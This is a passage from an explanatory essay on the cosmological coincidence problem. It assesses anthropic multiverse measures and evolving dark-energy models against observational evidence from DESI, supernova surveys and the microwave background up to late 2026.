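| Λ | Halos cannot form | The force towards low density outweighs the one towards large Λ | 139 times below the maximum |
| t_obs | The patch or diamond empties | Long delays are favored | 10.1 billion years, against a predicted 11.0 |
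| Strength of the primordial density variations | Gas cools by scattering the background radiation | Strong variations are favored, and this kind of cooling prevents habitable galaxies | 120 times below the predicted value |

The first step relates the time when halos form to the time their gas takes to cool. The next two steps add t_Λ and t_obs, and the last adds the latest time at which the background radiation can cool the gas.

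The last step is the weakest. Bousso, Hall and Nomura don't explain why cooling by the background radiation would make galaxies uninhabitable. That cooling became ineffective 360 million years after the big bang, nearly 50 times earlier than t_Λ, so calling the two times coincident is a stretch. The third step is more impressive numerically, but it needs a preference for late observers that nobody has derived.

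This method can also provide evidence against a measure. De Simone, Guth and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the cosmological constant with the scale-factor cutoff measure*, proposed counting only what happens before space has expanded by a fixed factor. They found that this strongly suppresses values of Λ more than about ten times ours, in good agreement with observation. Bousso and colleagues dispute how that calculation treats galaxies, where space is not expanding. In their version of the cutoff, observers inside galaxies still count after t_Λ, so only the failure of halos to form limits Λ. The force on Λ is then 1, and 1 in 139 observers, or 0.7 percent, would be as far below the boundary as we are. The measure conflicts with the data at the 2σ level.

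The causal patch halves the force on Λ because the patch contains more matter where Λ is smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the preference for late observers halves the force again, to 1/4. About 29 percent of observers would then be at least as far from the boundary as we are. The patch passes the test, but partly because the preference can be adjusted to fit the data.

### Dropping galaxies and entropy

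Two papers from 2010 try to explain the coincidence from the shape of the causal region alone. In *A geometric solution to the coincidence problem*, Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues (2010) assume only that observers are made of matter or radiation, and that Λ and the curvature of space do not help observers to form. They make no assumptions about galaxies or entropy production.

The argument is simplest in a flat universe, for observers who live at a fixed time t_obs. Per logarithmic interval of t_Λ, regions where t_Λ is ten times longer are a hundred times rarer but contain ten times as much matter in the patch, so they are ten times less likely to be observed. Once t_Λ is shorter than t_obs, the matter in the patch falls as exp(−3t_obs/t_Λ). The most likely t_Λ is therefore close to t_obs, whatever t_obs is. Λ has no effect on how observers form until it starts to dominate, so we don't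 need to know what the observers are like.

But bubble universes start out highly curved, and in some of them curvature overtakes matter before Λ does. The matter in the patch then grows as t_Λ² instead of t_Λ, which exactly cancels the rarity of small Λ. The longer paper, *Geometric origin of coincidences and hierarchies in the landscape*, states that for a fixed t_obs, counting observers in the patch therefore does not predict the coincidence, since t_Λ could be any amount longer than t_obs.

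To explain the coincidence, Bousso and colleagues let t_obs vary and assume that the number of observations per unit of matter grows as t_obs^(1+p), with p above zero. (This p is not the multiverse force.) Late observers are then so numerous that t_obs and the onset of curvature both move up to the largest t_Λ available. In regions where curvature stays unimportant, the chance that t_Λ is within a factor f of t_obs is 1 − f^(−1−p), which is at least 90 percent for a factor of ten. If p is zero or negative, most observers live as early as they can and t_Λ is far longer than t_obs, so the explanation fails.

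Bousso and colleagues give two reasons to expect a positive p. Complex life needs long chains of events, and energy comes in smaller units at later times, so the same mass can build something more complicated. Both reasons suggest that the number of observers grows, but neither shows that it grows faster than t_obs. The geometric argument replaces assumptions about galaxies with an assumption about how the average number of observers changes over time across all kinds of vacuum, and this assumption is much harder to check.

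If the assumption holds, the argument also explains why t_Λ is so long. A finite set of vacua has a smallest positive Λ, roughly one divided by the number of vacua that can form and contain observers. Our Λ then implies about 10¹²³ such vacua. Some string theory estimates are compatible with this number but are too uncertain to test it.

### Negative Λ and the end of time

These successes apply only to positive Λ. A region with negative Λ eventually collapses, but its patch can contain a great deal of matter first, especially if curvature dominates early. The 2007 paper, which kept the rest of physics fixed, found preliminarily that negative values were somewhat favored, though not by enough to make our positive value unlikely. When the rest of physics varies too, the preference can be overwhelming. If curvature could dominate from almost the Planck time without preventing observers from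 existing, negative values would be favored by a factor of around 10⁶¹.

Stronger conditions on observers could prevent this, for example if they need galaxies and early curvature stops galaxies from forming. But the geometric argument was meant to avoid such conditions. Bousso and colleagues suggest instead that the patch does not apply where Λ is zero or negative. They have some independent reason for this, because the patch is equivalent to another cutoff whose justification only covers eternally inflating regions. Still, a rule that doesn't cover negative Λ can't explain why Λ is positive.

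A second objection concerns observers whose lives cross the edge of the counted region. Suppose experimenters throughout the multiverse toss fair coins to decide whether volunteers will sleep for a minute or for billions of years. Before falling asleep, each volunteer gives the short sleep a 50 percent chance. But many of the long sleepers cross the edge before they wake, so most of the counted awakenings follow a short sleep. On waking, volunteers should therefore think the short sleep was more likely, even though they have learned only that they woke up, which they already expected.

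In *Eternal inflation predicts that time will end* (2010), Bousso, Freivogel and colleagues argued that the odds make sense only if some sleepers never wake because time ends at the cutoff. Under the most successful measures, time would probably end for our galaxy within the next 5 billion years. Guth and Vanchurin replied in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox* (2011) that time can continue forever if the cutoff only fixes the order in which we count. But this makes the cutoff a convention, and it is then harder to explain why this convention rather than another should determine what we expect to see. If the cutoff is instead a physical edge, something must cause it, and Bousso and colleagues list the lack of a known mechanism as an important open problem.

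### Agreement with a known value

Astronomers had measured Λ years before anyone calculated these distributions. Bousso and colleagues say that with only one measurement to compare, the 2007 result can show that the observed value was not unlikely, but not that the distribution is right. The 1σ ranges cover a factor of about 60 in one calculation and 140 in the other, so many incorrect measures could pass the same test.

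Bousso writes that much of the progress on measures has come from discarding those that conflict with observation. This is a sensible way to search, but the surviving measures then agree with the data partly because physicists selected them for it. The scale-factor cutoff shows how much freedom physicists have in defining a measure. Its original definition fails in regions that have stopped expanding, including our own galaxy, and physicists had noted at least four ways of completing it before Bousso proposed another in 2012.

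The diamond deserves more credit than a rule built to fit Λ, because its motivation came from black holes and its geometry cancels the flat prior. New predictions would be better evidence. The 2010 argument favors universes with curvature not far below the detectable level, but the predicted range is wide. With one plausible prior, an experiment able to detect a curvature contribution of one part in 10,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding any, so a null result would barely count against the measure.

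## Dark energy that changes with time

In the multiverse arguments, Λ differs between regions but stays fixed within each one. Other models need only one universe and let the density of dark energy change as space expands. Physicists hope that physics alone will then bring it close to the density of matter. Any such model has to set the date at which dark energy overtakes matter. If that takes a carefully chosen number, the number needs explaining just as the coincidence did.

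The models differ in their equation of state, w, which is the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. If w is constant, the density changes as a^(−3(1+w)). Matter has almost no pressure, so w = 0 and its density falls as 1/a³. Radiation has w = 1/3, so its density falls as 1/a⁴. Λ has w = −1, so its density stays constant.

### Tracker quintessence

Quintessence is dark energy in the form of a field that fills space and changes slowly. The field has kinetic energy from its motion and potential energy that depends on its value, and

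w = (kinetic − potential) / (kinetic + potential)

A field that barely moves has w close to −1 and acts like Λ. A fast-moving one has w close to 1, so its density falls as 1/a⁶.

Zlatev and colleagues found that for some potentials the field joins the same path, called the tracker solution, almost regardless of how it starts. Their simplest example has potential energy M^(4+α)/Q^α, where Q is the value of the field and M and α are constants. If the field starts with less energy than the tracker solution, the expansion of space acts as friction and holds it still until the expansion has slowed enough for it to roll. If it starts with more, it rolls quickly, loses energy, overshoots the tracker solution and then stays still until it can rejoin it. Starting densities that differ by nearly 100 orders of magnitude lead to the same history. However, a field that starts out much denser than radiation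 overshoots so far that it is still insignificant today.

While matter dominates, a field on this path has w = −2/(α+2). With α = 6, its density falls as 1/a^2.25, more slowly than that of matter, so the field eventually dominates. The field then slows almost to a stop, w drops towards −1 and the expansion accelerates.

This removes the need to set a tiny ratio of densities in the early universe, but M still determines when the field overtakes matter. That happens when Q reaches roughly the Planck mass, the natural mass scale of gravity. With α = 6, the field's density at that moment varies as M¹⁰, so the time when it overtakes matter varies as 1/M⁵. Doubling M would move that time from about 10 billion years after the big bang to about 300 million years, before most galaxies formed. Halving M would delay it to more than 300 billion years. Zlatev and colleagues choose M to match the measured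 density of matter.

M is less awkward than Λ because, for α of about 2 or more, it can lie above 1 gigaelectronvolt, among the ordinary energies of particle physics. But nothing in the model determines its value. In *Cosmological Tracking Solutions*, Steinhardt, Wang and Zlatev ask whether trackers can explain why quintessence matters now and not earlier. The best argument that they can is that, for most potentials, the field's share of the total energy grows faster as the universe ages, which makes the field more likely to dominate late than early. But "late" still covers an enormous range of dates. *Tracking Quintessence* (2023) concludes that tracker behavior goes "some way toward solving the coincidence problem", which seems about right.

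A field with an exponential potential can track matter perfectly, which would remove the coincidence. But galaxies could form only if the field's share of the energy stayed below 20 percent, and then the expansion would never accelerate. Dodelson and colleagues added ripples to the exponential potential so that dark energy dominates repeatedly. Egan and Lineweaver (2007), in *Dark-Energy Dynamics Required to Solve the Cosmic Coincidence*, note that nobody has yet shown how such a potential could arise from particle physics.

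### K-essence and the end of the radiation era

In k-essence models, which Armendariz-Picon, Mukhanov and Steinhardt set out in *Essentials of k-Essence*, the start of matter domination triggers the field's change into dark energy. The field's energy depends on its speed in a more complicated way than ordinary kinetic energy does. While radiation dominates, the field settles at w = 1/3, so its density remains a small, fixed fraction of the radiation's. Once matter dominates, the field cannot track the matter density in the same way. Its density drops by several orders of magnitude, w moves close to −1, and the field then behaves like a cosmological constant until the matter density falls to its level. This behavior need not last, and in the example in *A Dynamical Solution to the Problem of a Small Cosmological Constant*, w eventually settles at −0.55.

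The trigger for k-essence, matter overtaking radiation, came about 50,000 years after the big bang, when the universe was about 1/3,400 of its present size. Dark energy took over some 10 billion years later. If k-essence is roughly constant after its drop, its density must fall to about one 18-billionth of the matter density at the time of the trigger. The end of the radiation era does not explain why it would fall to that value.

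Garriga and Vilenkin object that the parameters of k-essence can put t_Λ long before or long after t_G. The model explains why dark energy took over after the radiation era, but not why it did so around when galaxies formed. It is also doubtful that k-essence avoids fine-tuning. In *K-essence and the coincidence problem*, Malquarti and colleagues examined the models published up to then and found that only a small region of possible starting conditions leads to the desired behavior.

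### Energy exchange between dark energy and matter

In interacting models, dark energy and matter exchange energy through a non-gravitational interaction, which no known symmetry forbids. This exchange can keep the ratio of their densities constant. Suppose dark energy has w = −1 and turns into matter just fast enough to preserve today's 31/69 split. The conversion must then replace 69 percent of the density that matter loses to expansion. Both densities would fall as 1/a^0.93, and later observers would find the same coincidence.

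But the ratio cannot always have been steady. If it had been, matter at a = 0.1 would have been only 8.5 times as dense as today instead of 1,000 times, and the expansion would always have been accelerating, which would have prevented galaxies from forming. The model needs an earlier phase in which matter dominates, and something has to end that phase at the right time. Some versions use the end of the radiation era, which leaves the same gap of 10 billion years as in k-essence. In another version, by the physicist Luca Amendola, the strength of the interaction and the shape of the potential determine both the final ratio and the history that leads to it. Egan and Lineweaver had to tune these parameters to make the final ratio match today's.

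Lahav and Shah (2026) warn in *ΛCDM in a courtroom* that an exchange of energy would also change how matter collapses under gravity, which could spoil existing models of how galaxies and clusters form.

### Acceleration switched on by structure

*Solving the Cosmic Coincidence Problem* (Contaldi and Pieroni, 2026) links dark energy to the growth of halos. The model has two fields, the first of which makes up dark matter. The second rests at zero and contributes no energy while matter is spread smoothly. When dark matter collapses into halos, its small-scale fluctuations push the second field's resting point away from zero, which gives the field energy in and around each halo. Averaged over large distances, this energy acts as smooth dark energy. Its density is proportional to the fraction of space that halos fill times a factor for the strength of the push. Contaldi and Pieroni assume that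 this factor grows as a power of the scale factor, a.

Of the four kinds of model, this one comes closest to explaining why t_Λ is near t_G, because dark energy can't take over before halos exist. It could still take over much later, since the strength of the push is a free parameter. In the main example, the energy in a given volume of halo grows in proportion to a. If that continued, a push that produced a hundredth of the energy would make dark energy take over about six times later. Making a constant Λ a hundred times smaller would make it take over ten times later, so the improvement is modest. The smallest halo that counts is also adjustable, and including smaller halos makes dark energy appear earlier.

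Contaldi and Pieroni assume that some unknown symmetry sets the ordinary vacuum energy to zero, and they acknowledge that the smallness problem remains. The new energy also must not disrupt the halos that drive it. If it stayed inside them, it would be about five times as dense there as the dark matter, so it has to spread well beyond them, to about 1.3 million light-years in one example.

### Whether evolving models are needed

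Many models are designed to keep the two densities similar for as long as possible. In tracker and k-essence models, however, the densities are comparable only briefly. Egan and Lineweaver argue that the goal itself is mistaken, because a model should be judged by how many observers live while the densities are similar, regardless of how long that period lasts.

Phantom dark energy has w below −1 and grows denser as space expands. With w = −1.25, it would tear the universe apart 57.5 billion years after the big bang, and the densities of matter and dark energy would be within a factor of ten of each other for 12 percent of that lifetime. This makes the coincidence unsurprising only if observers are spread evenly over time.

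To test evolving models in general, Egan and Lineweaver used a common approximation:

w = w0 + wa(1 − a)

Here w0 is today's value, and wa describes how w changes, with a negative wa meaning w was lower in the past. Measurements at the time allowed w0 anywhere from about −1.4 to −0.6 and wa from −2.2 to 1.4. Egan and Lineweaver combined the allowed histories with their earlier estimate of when observers exist, which they based on the ages of Earth-like planets. In every realistic case, a significant fraction of observers saw the two densities at least as close as they are today. They concluded that the coincidence gives no reason to design models with long or repeated periods of similar densities.

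The result relies on the assumption that observers take about 4 billion years to evolve. It is also less surprising than it sounds, because any model that fits the data must have dark energy overtaking matter fairly recently, and most of the observers in the calculation live within several billion years of the present. Egan and Lineweaver explicitly set aside whether a model needs tuned parameters to fit the data. Their test therefore responds to those who want the densities to stay similar for longer, but it does not explain why t_Λ is close to t_G.

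### The evidence by late 2026

Astronomers look for changes in dark energy by measuring how distance grows with redshift, the stretching of light by cosmic expansion. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey in Arizona, uses a characteristic separation between galaxies as a ruler. Type Ia supernovae, exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness, give a second measure of distance. Astronomers infer conditions in the early universe from the cosmic microwave background.

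In 2025, DESI's data together with the microwave background and supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey favored an evolving w over a constant Λ at 4.2σ. Two teams then improved the calibration and modeling of the supernova samples, and the preference shrank. Lahav and Shah list these fits, all of which use the same DESI data:

| Supernovae | w0 | wa | Preference for evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Energy Survey, original | −0.75 ± 0.06 | −0.86 (+0.23, −0.20) | 4.2σ |
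| Dark Energy Survey, recalibrated | −0.80 ± 0.05 | −0.72 ± 0.21 | 3.2σ |
| Union3.1, an updated compilation | −0.72 ± 0.08 | −0.95 (+0.29, −0.26) | 3.4σ |

A third compilation, Pantheon+, gives 2.8σ, according to García-García, Ferreira and Wolf (2026), in *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy*.

Measurements published since then have weakened the case a little further. In August 2026, *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues) reported measurements of hydrogen absorption in the light of distant quasars, which traces matter when the universe was 30 percent of its present size. The preference for evolving dark energy is now 2.7σ for DESI with the microwave background, down from 3.1σ, and 3.2σ with supernovae added. In September, Omori, Wu and colleagues published *SPT-3G D1*, a map of how matter bends the microwave background, made with the South Pole Telescope. Combining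 it with DESI and other microwave background data, without supernovae, gave a preference of about 2σ. These analyses share much of their data, so they aren't independent tests of whether dark energy evolves.

The Dark Energy Survey's Year 6 analysis points in the same direction. A constant-w fit to its data, DESI's and the recalibrated supernovae gives w = −0.96 ± 0.03 without using the microwave background. If dark energy evolves, its average w is near −1 for no obvious reason, which would be a new coincidence.

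Supernova calibration remains the weakest part of the evidence. If supernovae from when the universe was two thirds of its present size seemed 0.02 magnitudes too faint compared with nearby ones, the distance error would be just under 1 percent. Turyshev (2026) calculates in *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* that, with w0 held fixed, this error alone would shift wa by −0.56, most of the value in the recalibrated fit.

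Neutrinos used to provide a separate argument that dark energy changes with time. With a constant Λ, earlier data limited the sum of the three neutrino masses to at most 0.048 electronvolts, below the laboratory minimum of 0.058. Omori and colleagues raise that limit to 0.072, which removes the conflict unless the masses follow the less favored "inverted" order, where the sum must be at least 0.098.

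Lahav and Shah translate 3.2σ into odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of evolving dark energy, but 3.2σ is well below the 5σ that physicists usually require for a discovery. Cortês, Lahav and Liddle (2025), in *Cosmological Parameters*, found no secure evidence for any extension of the standard model. Dark energy may evolve, but the evidence is still too weak to base an explanation of the coincidence on it.

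The evidence also doesn't favor the models built to solve the coincidence problem. In the fits, w was below −1 in the past and is above it today, crossing −1 at a ≈ 0.75. In ordinary quintessence, w can't go below −1. In a tracker model, w falls towards −1 as the field comes to dominate, so wa should be positive, but it is negative in every fit in the table. García-García and colleagues find that the data barely distinguish quintessence from Λ, and that more general fields fit somewhat better but predict new forces that nobody has detected.

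Contaldi and Pieroni's model has roughly the right shape because its dark energy grows as halos form and later thins out. They found that one example agrees well with DESI's results for most quantities, but they have not yet fitted the model to the data.

### What the favored evolution would mean for "why now?"

The equation for w gives the density of dark energy relative to today:

ρ(a)/ρ(today) = a^(−3(1+w0+wa)) · exp(−3wa(1−a))

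With w0 = −0.75 and wa = −0.86, close to the 4.2σ fit, this becomes a^1.83 · exp(2.58(1−a)). The table compares the result with matter, using today's split of 31% matter and 69% dark energy.

| Scale factor | Matter relative to today | Dark energy relative to today | Matter ÷ dark energy | Same ratio with constant Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.71 | 2.8 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
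| 0.5 | 8 | 1.02 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 | 450 |

Dark energy in this fit does not track matter. Its density peaks at a = 0.71 and is lower at earlier times, when matter was far denser. When the universe was a tenth of its present size, the ratio of matter to dark energy in the fit is nearly seven times what it would be with a constant Λ. Confirming this kind of evolution would therefore not by itself explain why the two densities match now, and it would sharpen the contrast with the past.

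If the same formula continued to hold in the future, dark energy would never be more than about five times as dense as matter, acceleration would end in 5 or 6 billion years, and matter would dominate again once the universe was nearly four times its present size. The densities would stay within a factor of ten of each other for more than 100 billion years, which would make the coincidence much less surprising for anyone who expects observers to live late in the universe's history. But the formula is only a convenient fit to data about the past, and no measurement supports extending it that far.

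### Arguments that assume a constant Λ

The anthropic calculations describe each region by a single value of ρ_Λ. If dark energy evolves, they must also include how its density changes with time. The effect on early galaxies could be small. In the worked example, dark energy had 41 percent of its present density at a = 0.2, when Weinberg assumed the first galaxies formed. If other regions evolved in the same way, his upper limit on today's dark energy density would rise by a factor of about 2.4.

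The causal patch is more vulnerable, because it empties only if acceleration continues. If acceleration ended permanently, signals from ever more distant matter would eventually arrive, and the patch would keep filling. The argument linking t_obs to t_Λ would then lose the cutoff it depends on.

Selection among regions is still possible if dark energy changes with time. Garriga and Vilenkin let a slowly changing field differ between regions. Its kinetic energy is negligible, so each region in effect has its own constant Λ. For one simple potential, the mass that controls the slope can take any value across 47 orders of magnitude, but all of these values are so small that they are difficult to justify.

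If a quintessence field had w = −0.75, an eighth of its energy would be kinetic, which is too much for that approximation. The calculation would then have to follow the field as it rolls within each region, as well as count how often each starting value occurs. The starting value would help determine when dark energy overtakes matter, so selection could act on it much as it acts on Λ.
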